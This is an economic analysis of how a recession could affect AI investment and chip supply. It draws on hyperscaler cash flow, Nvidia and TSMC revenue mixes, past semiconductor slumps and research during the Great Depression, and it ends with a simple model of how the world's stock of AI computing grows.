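Rising share values can make a supplier look richer than its cash flow alone would. Alphabet recorded $135.8 billion of gains on its investments in the first half of 2026, compared with operating cash flow of $84.9 billion. Those gains cover all its securities, though Anthropic is one of its largest holdings. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on shares. Investment gains make it easier to borrow or sell new shares, but they could vanish in a recession, when a company would most need outside money.

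### How much a recession would take away

Large internet companies have come through recent downturns well. These figures show the change in full-year revenue, with the worst quarter's year-on-year change in brackets.

| Income | 2009 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google advertising | +8% | +9% (−8%) | +7% (−4%) |
| Facebook/Meta advertising | private company | +21% | −1% (−4%) |
| Amazon's cloud | not reported | +30% | +29% |

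None of these years is a good guide to a long contraction. In 2009, total US ad spending fell by about 12%, but online ad spending fell by only 3% because advertisers were moving away from newspapers and television. They have since moved most of their budgets online, so Google and Meta will have less to take from other media in the next recession. In 2020, governments supported household incomes while the pandemic pushed shopping online. In 2022, the US was not in an officially declared recession, and part of Meta's trouble came from Apple's new limits on tracking iPhone users, which made ads harder to target.

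Cloud income kept growing in 2020 and 2022, but AWS's growth slowed from 40% at the end of 2021 to 12% by mid-2023 as customers looked for savings. Cloud companies now depend much more on AI developers, and no recession has tested how reliably these customers would pay. The closest precedent may be the dot-com crash, when start-ups that had bought advertising with investors' money ran out of cash. US online advertising revenue fell by about a quarter between 2000 and 2002.

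Capital spending can also fall much further than income. Google cut its capital spending by two-thirds in 2009, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion, even though its revenue grew that year.

A simple calculation shows what a recession could do at the companies' present size. At their latest quarterly rates, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon take in about $660 billion a year from advertising, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft about $560 billion from cloud services and related software. The four companies' operating cash flow comes to about $700 billion a year, and their plans for 2026 imply capital spending of about $730 billion. The loss of operating cash flow is then

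L = k(660a + 560c)

where L is in billions of dollars, a and c are the proportions by which advertising and cloud revenue fall, and k is the share of lost revenue that comes out of cash flow. The table assumes that k is 0.6. Data centres and staff cost nearly as much when sales fall, but taxes and payments to partner websites go down. The calculation leaves out shop and device sales, which earn much less.

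| Recession | Fall in advertising | Fall in cloud | Cash flow left | Share of capital spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $700 billion | 96% |
| Mild | 5% | 0% | $680 billion | 93% |
| Like US advertising in 2009 | 12% | 5% | $636 billion | 87% |
| Like the dot-com crash | 25% | 20% | $534 billion | 73% |

The falls in cloud revenue are guesses, since the industry has never had one this large. If k were 0.8 in the worst case, cash flow would cover only about two-thirds of capital spending. Microsoft's surplus also hides larger gaps at the other three companies, whose cash flow covers about 84% of their planned spending even before a recession.

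These four companies would remain very profitable in all but the worst cases and could keep building on a large scale from their own income. The effect would be larger if investors also withdrew. In the dot-com case, the companies would then have to cut capital spending by 27% to stay within their cash flow, unless they drew on savings. They might want to cut more, as Google did in 2009, but some of their purchase commitments would limit how quickly they could.

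Even flat revenue would disrupt their plans. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its sales. If sales instead stayed at today's rate of $184 billion a year, AWS would be about $177 billion a year short of that forecast by late 2028.

AI developers have less financial slack than the hyperscalers because their commitments are much larger than their revenue. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at $44 billion a year and its computing payments were spread evenly over seven years, roughly the length of its Microsoft contract. Before salaries and other costs, its $131 billion of cash would cover the gap between revenue and computing payments for less than two years if it owes $800 billion, or about seven years if it owes $441 billion. Payments will probably start lower and rise later, which would give Anthropic more time. OpenAI would probably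 need new money sooner because it already loses more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue.

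## How far AI still relies on consumer demand today

Nvidia and TSMC publish sales data that show roughly how much they still depend on device buyers, although both use categories that mix household and business customers.

### Who buys from Nvidia and TSMC

Gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue has shrunk even though gamers are spending more. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

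| Period | Total revenue | Data centres | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 88% | 9% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 90% | 7% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 93% | not reported |

Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 41% to $16.0 billion in the year to January 2026, but its data-centre revenue grew by 68%. Nvidia then moved gaming into a category called Edge Computing, which also covers workstations, mobile base stations, robots and cars. Our World in Data (2026) found that the new category equals the sum of everything Nvidia used to report outside data centres. Gaming made up 72% of that sum in the last year Nvidia reported it separately. If the proportion hasn't changed, gaming earned about $5.9 billion of Edge Computing's $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, and made up about 5% of Nvidia's total revenue. The real figure is probably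 lower, because Nvidia attributed the category's growth in early 2026 to workstations and reported slower demand for consumer PCs, in a statement quoted by Wccftech.

Households' indirect contribution is probably several times larger. Nvidia's "hyperscale" customers, which include public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, spent $60.1 billion in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer. Consumer demand supplied roughly 54% of the operating profit of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. If the same share of hyperscale customers' chip spending came from consumers, households supplied about $32 billion of Nvidia's quarterly revenue through advertising, shopping and subscriptions. This is a crude estimate, partly because several of these companies also borrow. It also depends on which customers Nvidia counts as hyperscale. When Nvidia reclassified a single customer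 in 2026, hyperscale revenue for the quarter to April rose from $37.9 billion to $43.1 billion, according to its restated figures.

TSMC depends more on device makers than Nvidia does. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21% (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). The third-quarter 2025 split comes from TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*, and the dollar amounts are calculated from the shares and total revenue.

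| Period | Computing | Smartphones | Smartphone revenue per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (average) | 51% | 35% | $7.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 57% | 30% | $9.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 66% | 22% | $8.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 68% | 21% | $9.8 billion |

Phone companies paid TSMC almost exactly as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Their share of TSMC's revenue fell because computing revenue rose by about two-thirds, from $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion.

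Only part of that computing revenue comes from AI, because the category also covers PCs and consoles. In January 2026, TSMC said AI accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $22 billion. It then expected accelerator revenue to grow by 55% to 60% a year. At that rate, accelerators would make up about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2026. If accelerator revenue doubled instead, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue has, the share would be about a quarter.

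That estimate leaves out the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres, so AI's full share is between a fifth and two-thirds. Phones alone still bring in 21%, and PC and console chips add to that. Direct consumer demand may therefore be about as important to TSMC as accelerators, even though it has become a minor part of Nvidia's business.

### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, PC shipments fell by more than a quarter and phone shipments by about 14%, according to the research firm IDC. Many people had bought new devices during the pandemic and didn't need others so soon. The decline was a test of how AI hardware would fare if device sales dropped.

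Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 27% in the year to January 2023, to $9.1 billion, and was down 46% in the final quarter. Nvidia's *Q4FY23 CFO Commentary* attributes the fall to weak economic conditions, disruption from COVID-19 and retailers' need to clear unsold stock. Cryptocurrency miners had also been buying gaming cards, mainly to mine Ethereum, which stopped requiring them in September 2022. Nvidia's own inventory doubled, to $5.2 billion.

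Nvidia's operating profit fell by $5.8 billion, to $4.2 billion, but lower gross profit accounted for only $2.1 billion of the drop. The company chose to spend $2.1 billion more on research and development, raising the total to $7.3 billion, and wrote off $1.4 billion after its failed attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. Higher selling and administrative costs made up the rest. Nvidia also spent $10.0 billion buying back its own shares that year, so it was not short of money for research.

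Nvidia (2023) reported that its data-centre revenue grew by 41% over the same period, to $15.0 billion. Most of the growth came from hyperscalers, though some cloud companies bought chips partly to provide services back to Nvidia. The following year, gaming revenue recovered by 15%, while Nvidia reported a 244% rise in revenue from data-centre processors.

TSMC and the memory makers did worse. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% in 2023, to $69 billion. Its revenue from phone chips fell from about $30 billion to $26 billion, but its computing revenue fell only from $31 billion to $30 billion, which limited the overall decline. TSMC cut its capital spending by 16% but kept building and brought its 3-nanometre process into volume production.

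Memory prices collapsed because manufacturers had built too much capacity for PCs and phones. Micron's revenue halved in its 2023 fiscal year. The company sold memory for less than it cost to make, lost $5.8 billion and cut its capital spending by about 40%. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, or about $6 billion, and cut its investment by more than half. It tried to protect spending on HBM, so most of the cuts were to ordinary memory.

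AI developers got the chips they most wanted soon afterwards. The four largest hyperscalers' combined capital spending was roughly flat in 2023, but they shifted it towards accelerators after ChatGPT's success. AI hardware therefore kept advancing through a two-year fall in device sales, even when that fall caused heavy losses for memory makers.

However, the slump was limited to devices, and it began when Nvidia and TSMC had large reserves. Households kept spending on travel and other services, so hyperscalers kept most of the advertising income that funded their budgets. AI demand also happened to surge when device sales were weakest. If ChatGPT had come out three years later, TSMC and the memory makers might have cut their investment further.

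A consumer slump may make AI hardware more expensive a few years later, even if it does little harm to AI in the year it happens. A memory fab takes two to three years to build and equip, so the cuts of 2023 probably left manufacturers with less capacity than they would otherwise have had when AI companies began ordering far more memory in 2025 and 2026.

### The memory shortage of 2026

By 2026, device makers were competing with AI companies for memory and often losing. AI data centres need large amounts of ordinary memory for their servers as well as HBM. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial memory to consumers, after almost 30 years, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

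In February 2026, the research firm Gartner forecast that prices of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise by a combined 130% by the end of the year. It expected PC shipments to fall by about 10% and phone shipments by about 8%, while IDC expected phone shipments to fall by 13%. Later company results, including the drop in Microsoft's Windows and device revenue, are consistent with weaker device sales. On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. Phone companies paid TSMC about as much as they had a year earlier, but they probably bought fewer leading-edge wafers because those had become more expensive.

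Memory makers have been very profitable. SK Hynix made a loss in 2023, but its operating profit reached 47 trillion won in 2025, before most of the price rises. Wei said in July that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin, which means the company spends $14 to make memory that it sells for $100.

AI companies can outbid device makers for memory because accelerators are so profitable. HBM makes up about two-thirds of component costs, and all production costs come to about 25 cents per dollar of revenue, so memory costs Nvidia at most about 17 cents of each dollar. If memory prices doubled and Nvidia didn't raise its own, its gross margin would fall from 75% to about 58%, still far above what most manufacturers earn. A company that makes a $40 gross profit on a $200 phone containing $30 of memory would lose three-quarters of that profit from the same doubling.

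Nvidia expects higher costs to reduce its gross margin to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Nvidia has revised its pricing for the following fiscal year because of rising costs, so its customers will probably pay some of the increase.

The shortage is good evidence that AI buyers can take capacity away from consumers when there isn't enough for both, but weaker evidence that AI buyers no longer need consumers. If device makers pay 130% more per unit of memory but buy 10% less, their total payments to memory makers roughly double. Households may therefore be getting less memory while contributing more towards the next generation of memory fabs than they did before the shortage.

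It also can't show what would happen if AI companies and device makers both stopped buying. Memory makers are planning new fabs while memory prices are at levels that only a shortage could support. When those fabs open, device makers will be the most obvious customers for any output that AI companies don't want.

### A fab without phone customers

A rough calculation suggests that AI buyers could afford to run an advanced fab without phone companies. Suppose each wafer carries $12,000 of fixed cost and $6,000 of variable cost, and yields 50 large AI chips. If the fab loses its phone customers and its output falls to a fraction q of what it was, the cost of each chip is

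C = (12,000/q + 6,000)/50

The table compares this cost with the $34,000 price of an H100.

| Output remaining | Cost per chip | Share of H100 price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $360 | 1.1% |
| 50% | $600 | 1.8% |
| 25% | $1,080 | 3.2% |
| 10% | $2,520 | 7.4% |

Halving the fab's output would add $240 to the cost of an H100, which Nvidia could easily afford. It would add $480 to the cost of a B300, which contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one. Even if the fab lost 90% of its output, an H100 would cost only about $2,200 more.

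TSMC doesn't publish its cost per wafer, but the assumptions seem cautious. Press reports put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at around $30,000. At TSMC's average gross margin of 66%, such a wafer would cost about $10,000 to make, although a new process costs more than average. The assumed yield of 50 chips per wafer is less certain. A mature process is expected to produce 29 perfect chips per wafer. At that yield, halving the number of wafers made would raise the cost per chip from $621 to $1,034, which is still a small part of the selling price.

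Phone customers matter much more when a process is new. At the early defect rate of 0.5 per square centimetre, a wafer yields only about one defect-free chip of the H100's size. That chip would cost $18,000 in a full fab and $30,000 in a half-empty one. Spare circuits would reduce both figures, but the company would still pay a lot to help TSMC find the faults. Chiplets largely avoid this problem. The same wafer would yield about 388 working chiplets of one square centimetre, enough for 48 sets of eight. Each set would cost $375 in a full fab and $625 in a half-empty one, before packaging.

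In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC generated about $28.7 billion of operating cash flow and spent $13.9 billion on fabs and equipment. If it had lost all its phone revenue and its costs had not fallen, it would still have had $18.9 billion, enough to cover that spending before dividends. The second quarter would have been much tighter, with $16.0 billion left to cover $15.7 billion of spending.

Based on its third-quarter figures, TSMC could have lost up to 32% of its revenue without having to cut capital spending, borrow or draw on savings. Phones and its "internet of things" category, which includes smart home devices, account for 25% of revenue. PC processors and game consoles could take the total past 32%, but TSMC doesn't report them separately. The test is deliberately harsh because it ignores that TSMC would buy fewer materials and need to build fewer fabs if it had fewer customers.

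AI buyers could pay more if they had to. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and its operating expenses, which include all its research as well as sales and administration, run at about $12.5 billion a year. Together these come to around $75 billion, less than the $77.5 billion operating profit Nvidia made in a single quarter.

These calculations show that AI buyers could support advanced manufacturing on their own while demand for accelerators is strong, but not that they could do so during a contraction, when Nvidia's profit and TSMC's revenue from AI would fall together. They also assume that manufacturers would agree to build for a handful of customers. A foundry that depended entirely on AI might ask for long contracts or advance payment before starting on a new node.

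### What consumers still supply

Phone companies are still important customers for new nodes. TSMC plans to begin volume production on its next node, A14, in 2028. Wei reported strong interest in A14 from both phone and AI customers, who could share the cost of improving its yields.

Consumer products have also filled fabs that TSMC can now use for AI. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and moving production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. Phone buyers helped pay for much of that equipment years ago, so TSMC can expand its output of AI chips faster than if it had to build every line from scratch.

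If AI orders fell, device makers could make up much less of the lost revenue than they once could. If accelerators bring in 25% of TSMC's revenue and orders for them halve, TSMC would lose about $5.8 billion a quarter, and its phone revenue would have to grow by 60% to replace it. Phone companies might use some of the free capacity if TSMC lowered its prices, since the memory shortage is only one reason their products are expensive, but cheaper processors would not lead people to buy 60% more phones. TSMC's $126 billion of cash and investments, about two years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, would probably protect it better.

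Households also help pay for AI services. Losing that income would probably hurt AI developers more than losing gamers or phone buyers, because the income helps fund new orders for accelerators. AI's dependence on consumers has shifted from device buyers to users of services that run in data centres.

### Has AI made the chip industry more fragile?

Chipmakers that no longer need device buyers may now face more risk, because accelerator sales depend on far fewer purchasing decisions. A phone maker sells to hundreds of millions of households, which don't all stop buying at once. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, argues that spending on AI infrastructure now largely determines Nvidia's financial results.

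TSMC is now less exposed to a downturn in phones than it was in 2023, and more exposed to a downturn in data centres. With its 2023 mix of customers, a 40% fall in computing sales would have reduced its revenue by 17%, and a 40% fall in phone sales would have reduced it by 15%. With its mix in the third quarter of 2026, the same falls would reduce it by 27% and 8%.

On TSMC's July call, an analyst at Arete Research suggested that the company's top five customers had become more important than at any point in its history. Wei replied that this didn't worry him, because many new companies were entering the AI industry. But new companies only reduce the risk if their money comes from different sources, and many AI companies rely on the same investors and cloud providers.

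Wei is more cautious about the orders themselves. He said he believed every customer was telling the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since several companies may be planning to win the same business. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he isn't sure whether it will dip along the way.

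Investors' confidence can change much faster than orders. Takahashi (2026), in *Nvidia's October quarter earnings hit $115.8B, up 103%*, reports that Nvidia's market value fell by about a third in a month, from $5.5 trillion to $3.72 trillion, although its revenue had doubled in a year. Investors were selling AI shares generally, but Huang had also resigned without a successor, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure doubts about AI.

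Nvidia's sales could fall by almost 90% before it made an operating loss, provided that it could cut purchases from its suppliers just as quickly. Its operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, and at its current gross margin it could cover them with revenue of $12.3 billion.

Nvidia probably couldn't wait out a slump in accelerator sales as it did the gaming slump, when it could afford to keep $5.2 billion of inventory until sales recovered. Its $390 billion of supply commitments would cover more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate, and Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Ordering too many accelerators could cost Nvidia many times more than the gaming slump did, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. Nvidia might persuade suppliers to delay or cancel some deliveries, but TSMC and the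 memory makers would then be left with fabs they had built for those orders.

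## What past slumps did to chip investment and research

In 2001 and 2009, chipmakers had expensive fabs and too few orders to fill them. Both times they cut investment much more sharply than their sales fell, but they kept developing new nodes, and the market recovered within a few years. Neither slump lasted long enough to show how a prolonged contraction would affect chip investment and research, and the nearest example of one, in the 1930s, predates the chip industry.

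### Two slumps in chip sales

After the dot-com boom ended, businesses bought far fewer computers and much less networking equipment. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry forecasting body, had expected chip sales of $177 billion in 2001. In October it cut the forecast to about $139 billion, 32% below the record set in 2000, The Register (2001) reported. Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* confirms that total.

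Annual chip sales fell less during the financial crisis. AFP's *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001* (2009) puts the 2008 decline at 2.8%, although sales that December were 22% lower than a year earlier. Annual sales fell another 9% in 2009, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010), then rose by almost a third in 2010.

Sales of chip-making equipment fell further, dropping 41% in 2001, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002), and declining again the following year. They were only $15.9 billion in 2009, then grew 148% in 2010, according to SEMI (2011), the equipment makers' trade association.

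| | Dot-com slump | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales before | $204 billion (2000) | $256 billion (2007) |
| Chip sales at the lowest point | $139 billion (2001) | $226 billion (2009) |
| First year above the old peak | 2004 | 2010 |
| Equipment sales before | $47.7 billion (2000) | about $43 billion (2007) |
| Equipment sales at the lowest point | about $20 billion (2002) | $15.9 billion (2009) |
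| First year above the old peak | 2017 | 2011 |

Equipment sales took 17 years to pass their 2000 level (SEMI, 2017). This comparison exaggerates the damage, because 2000 was an exceptional boom year and chipmakers had bought more machines than they turned out to need.

Equipment orders are volatile because chipmakers buy machines mainly to grow. Suppose a company has 100 machines that each last ten years, and demand for its chips rises by 10% a year. It buys 20 machines a year, ten as replacements and ten for growth. If demand stops rising, it needs only the replacements, so its orders halve even though its sales haven't fallen. If demand falls by 10%, it can retire the ten oldest machines and order nothing.

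During past slumps, new chip manufacturing nodes arrived only a little late. Intel moved from 130 to 90 nanometres between mid-2001 and early 2004, and from 45 to 32 nanometres between late 2007 and early 2010, so each step took a few months longer than its usual two years. Intel could keep investing partly because it was rich. In 2001 its revenue fell by about a fifth, but it spent a record $7.3 billion on fabs and equipment.

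TSMC's 28-nanometre node slipped further. The company had expected to start production in early 2010 but didn't announce volume production until October 2011. A lack of money probably didn't cause the delay, because TSMC was increasing its research budget and the node used a difficult new transistor design. The slump probably harmed capacity more than research. Foundries cut their equipment orders, which may have contributed to Nvidia's shortage of 40-nanometre chips.

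### TSMC and the memory makers in 2009

TSMC had its largest fall in revenue to date in the first quarter of 2009, and in April it cut planned capital spending by about 20%, to $1.5 billion. Morris Chang returned as chief executive on 12 June. Within a week he had restored the budget to $1.9 billion, according to VPM Campus Photo's *TSMC revives its strategy for investment* (2009), a news report reposted on a blog. He also planned to spend 20% more on research and development and to expand the 1,200-person research team by 30%.

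TSMC ended up investing $2.7 billion that year. *TSMC Issues Bullish Biz Forecasts* (Liu, 2010) reports that the company planned to spend $4.8 billion in 2010, 94% of it on leading-edge capacity.

The investment was less risky than it looks. Customers were already restocking by June, and *Change at TSMC Top Management Arouses Concern* (Liu, 2009) noted that some might ask why Chang had come back after the worst was over. TSMC also stayed profitable throughout the downturn. It reported net income of $2.71 billion for 2009, almost exactly what it invested (TSMC, 2010).

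Chang didn't foresee how large the market would become either, but he only needed to believe that demand would return and to have the money to act on that belief. In June 2009 he expected TSMC's foundry revenue to reach $14 billion to $15 billion by 2018, according to Semiconductor Digest (2009). TSMC's 2018 revenue was about $34 billion, thanks largely to smartphones.

Memory makers had neither TSMC's profits nor its control over prices. They had built too many fabs before the crisis, and by 2008 many were selling DRAM for less than it cost to make. Qimonda, which the German chipmaker Infineon had spun off in 2006, was among the weakest. Infineon, the state of Saxony and a Portuguese bank discussed a €325 million rescue, but Qimonda ran out of cash and filed for insolvency in January 2009. Its engineers had been developing a new type of DRAM cell, and similar designs later became standard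 across the industry.

Public money sometimes only delayed a failure. Japan's Elpida received government-backed funding in 2009 but went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron acquired it the next year. Taiwan's memory makers survived, and *Taiwan's Chipmakers Embrace Bold Expansion Plans Amid Robust Market Recovery* (Liu, 2010) reports that they planned to raise about $4.3 billion to expand in 2010.

### Why fewer companies remain afterwards

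A slump can ruin a chipmaker even after demand recovers. Suppose two companies each make a memory chip for $1.00. During a slump, one can afford to move to the next node, which cuts its cost to 70 cents, while the other has to wait. If the price then settles at 90 cents, the stronger company earns 20 cents a chip, which it can invest in the node after that. Its rival loses 10 cents a chip and falls further behind.

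When a company fails, the survivors gain its customers and can spread their fixed costs over more chips. They can often buy its fabs and patents cheaply.

Rising fab costs would have reduced the number of chipmakers even without recessions. But slumps make the failures happen sooner, and the companies that fail are the ones with the least cash, not necessarily the ones with the worst technology.

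### Should companies do more research in a recession?

Economists influenced by Joseph Schumpeter have argued that research should increase when business is slow. In good times, an engineer might add $100,000 of value by helping with production or $90,000 by working on a new product, so the company keeps the engineer in production. If a recession reduces the value of production work to $70,000, research becomes the better choice.

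Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, compared this prediction with US data for 1954–2002. Either research spending or the number of industrial researchers fell in almost every recession year. The exception was the early 1980s, when research kept growing at its earlier rate.

Lack of credit doesn't seem to fully explain the falls. Barlevy also looked at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash or $150 million in net worth, roughly the top third by each measure, and found that their research growth dipped even more than average in recessions. If credit were the whole problem, these companies should have done more research during those periods.

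His explanation is that companies want to launch new products when customers have money, because rivals will soon copy them. In the example, the new product might be worth only $60,000 if it is sold in a weak market and competitors catch up before the recovery. The engineer would then still be more useful in production, even at $70,000. Using a later model, Barlevy (2007) concludes in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* that companies probably shift more research into booms than is best for society.

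A shortage of credit can lead companies to cut research in a slump. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French companies from 1994 to 2004 and treated a company as short of credit if it had recently failed to pay a supplier. In downturns, research rose at companies with no credit problems but fell at those with tight credit. This pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as security. At the most constrained companies, research fell sharply in recessions and did not rise by as much in upturns, so repeated slumps could do lasting damage.

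The cash-rich companies Barlevy studied cut research in slumps, while the French companies without credit problems that Aghion and colleagues studied did not. Part of the difference may be that Aghion and colleagues mainly measured research as a share of all investment. That share can rise in a slump because a company cuts its spending on machines by more than its spending on research.

The role of imitation is less certain. *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation* (Fabrizio and Tsolmon, 2014) found support for the idea that companies time their research to profit from booms before imitators arrive. A later reanalysis of the data, which treated missing research figures more carefully, confirmed that research falls in slumps. But how quickly products become obsolete and how strong patents are no longer made much difference, whereas outside financing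 did.

Research spending is much steadier than equipment spending. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Eberly and Crouzet, 2026) finds that research spending falls only mildly in recessions, and suggests that uncertainty gives companies a reason to experiment. Chip companies fit this pattern in 2009. TSMC hired researchers while the industry was sharply cutting equipment orders, and Nvidia raised its research budget through two years of losses.

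### Technical progress in the 1930s

US output fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression, and unemployment was still close to 10% in 1941. Yet Field argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of US history.

His main evidence is total factor productivity, or output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital that goes into producing it. Its growth rate is

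g_A = g_Y − αg_K − (1 − α)g_L

where g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is capital's share of income. Whatever growth the inputs don't explain counts as technical progress, along with better organisation and any errors in the data.

Outside farming, productivity in the private economy grew by 2.31% a year in 1929–1941, compared with 2.02% in 1919–1929. Over 12 years, those rates would produce gains of 32% and 27%. The result also depends on the end date. John Kendrick, whose data Field used, had stopped at 1937 and found growth of only 1.6% a year in the private economy as a whole. Field prefers 1941 because idle factories and workers distort the figures for 1937, when unemployment was over 14%. Rearmament had begun by 1941, but Field points out that only 2.5% of US military spending in 1941–1945 had taken place by the end of 1941.

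In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) dispute Kendrick's figures. Kendrick had made little allowance for workers' rising education, so some of what looked like technical progress came from better-qualified labour. After correcting for this, they estimate that productivity grew 1.86% a year in 1929–1941, more slowly than in 1948–1960 (1.98%) or 1960–1973 (2.21%). Even on their figures, progress remained fast through the worst contraction in modern US history.

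Industrial research grew too. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) reports that US manufacturers employed 6,274 researchers in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. DuPont developed nylon in these years. But national productivity also rose because governments built roads, bridges and dams that made private businesses more productive, and because railways reorganised while their stock of equipment shrank. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) finds that productivity in manufacturing grew only half as fast as it had in the 1920s. Manufacturing is the closest parallel to chipmaking, so the 1930s are less reassuring for chips than the national figures suggest.

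### From independent inventors to large companies

The Depression was much harder on independent inventors than on companies. Independent inventors obtained about 227,000 US patents in the 1920s but only 133,000 in the 1930s, while companies' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000. Total patenting fell by about a fifth.

In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2022), Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti tested whether the financial crisis contributed to this shift. They compared changes in patenting between counties where at least one bank suspended business in 1930–1933 and other counties in the same state. Patenting by independent inventors fell 13% more in the counties with bank suspensions, and the gap lasted 70 years. It was widest for young and inexperienced inventors and for less important patents. Large companies in the same counties increased their patenting, especially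 with young and inexperienced inventors.

Independent inventors seldom borrowed from banks. They relied on their own savings or on wealthy people nearby, so Babina and colleagues treat bank suspensions as a sign that local capital had become scarce. Other measures of financial trouble gave similar results, but local falls in retail sales and rises in unemployment did not. This suggests the cause was a shortage of money rather than of customers. But the two were closely linked in the 1930s, and 71% of counties counted as hard-hit, so the comparison can't fully separate them.

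Companies with research laboratories suffered less. Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas found in a 2014 study that bank distress reduced innovation at these companies, but mostly in industries that depended on outside finance. This helps reconcile the patent studies with Field's argument. Research continued through the Depression, but more of it took place inside companies that could pay for it themselves.

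### How far these lessons apply to AI

Hyperscalers resemble the large companies of the 1930s because they could pay for much AI research from their own income. Developers that rely on investors are more like the independent inventors. OpenAI, which needs investors to cover its losses, is more exposed than Anthropic, which has large cash reserves. If investors withdrew, many researchers would probably move to the richer companies rather than leave the field.

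Companies with cash don't always spend it, as Google's cuts in 2009 showed. Barlevy's account of imitation also fits AI developers. Rivals can often match a new model within months, which gives a developer a reason to delay an expensive training run until customers can pay for the result.

AI research may also be more vulnerable than research has usually been. In most industries, research spending goes largely on salaries, which companies protect in a slump. Leading AI companies devote more than half of all their spending to chips and computing time, so cutting equipment spending also cuts research. Schumpeter's argument could still apply to accelerators that a developer has already paid for. If fewer customers are using them, the developer can run experiments on the idle ones for little more than the cost of electricity.

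The chip industry has fewer spare suppliers than it had in 2009. Computer makers could replace Qimonda's memory with someone else's, but AI companies have no full substitute for TSMC or ASML. Still, ASML continued to develop EUV through the last crisis, even though its sales fell by almost half in 2009 and it made a loss.

TSMC's investment in 2009 also paid off because smartphones were about to create a huge new market. A slump in AI orders might not be followed by a new market like that. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that few customers outside AI are willing to pay more for advanced chips, so chipmaking would become unsustainable if AI failed. He thought at the time that AI progress was stalling, which has proved wrong, but his point about the lack of other buyers doesn't depend on that.

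Accelerators age much faster than the roads and dams of the 1930s, which lasted for decades, or old locomotives, which railways could keep running for longer. Suppose each accelerator lasts six years, and each year's purchases have provided twice as much computing as the previous year's. If all purchases then stopped, the industry would still have 89% of its computing after three years, because recent chips provide most of it, but only 51% after five years and none after six. Companies would keep some chips running longer than that. Even so, a pause in buying that did little harm in a slump as short as 2009's could be disastrous in one as long as that of the 1930s.

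## Modelling a long economic contraction

The simple model below gives a rough estimate of how far five years of weak spending would set back the world's stock of AI computing, meaning the combined power of all the AI chips in use. It is an original illustration, not a published forecast.

### How the stock grows

Next year's stock is this year's stock, minus the chips that owners retire, plus the chips they buy:

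S_next = S − R + M × p

S is this year's stock and R is the computing power of retired chips. M is spending on new chips, and p is price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. Retirements make little difference at first, so the basic model leaves them out.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July.

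That figure describes new sales, not the stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock's growth is already close to that rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the stock grew 2.6 times over a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The gains come unevenly, as buyers move to each new generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300, which combines B300 accelerators with an ordinary processor, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it does roughly 200 times the work.

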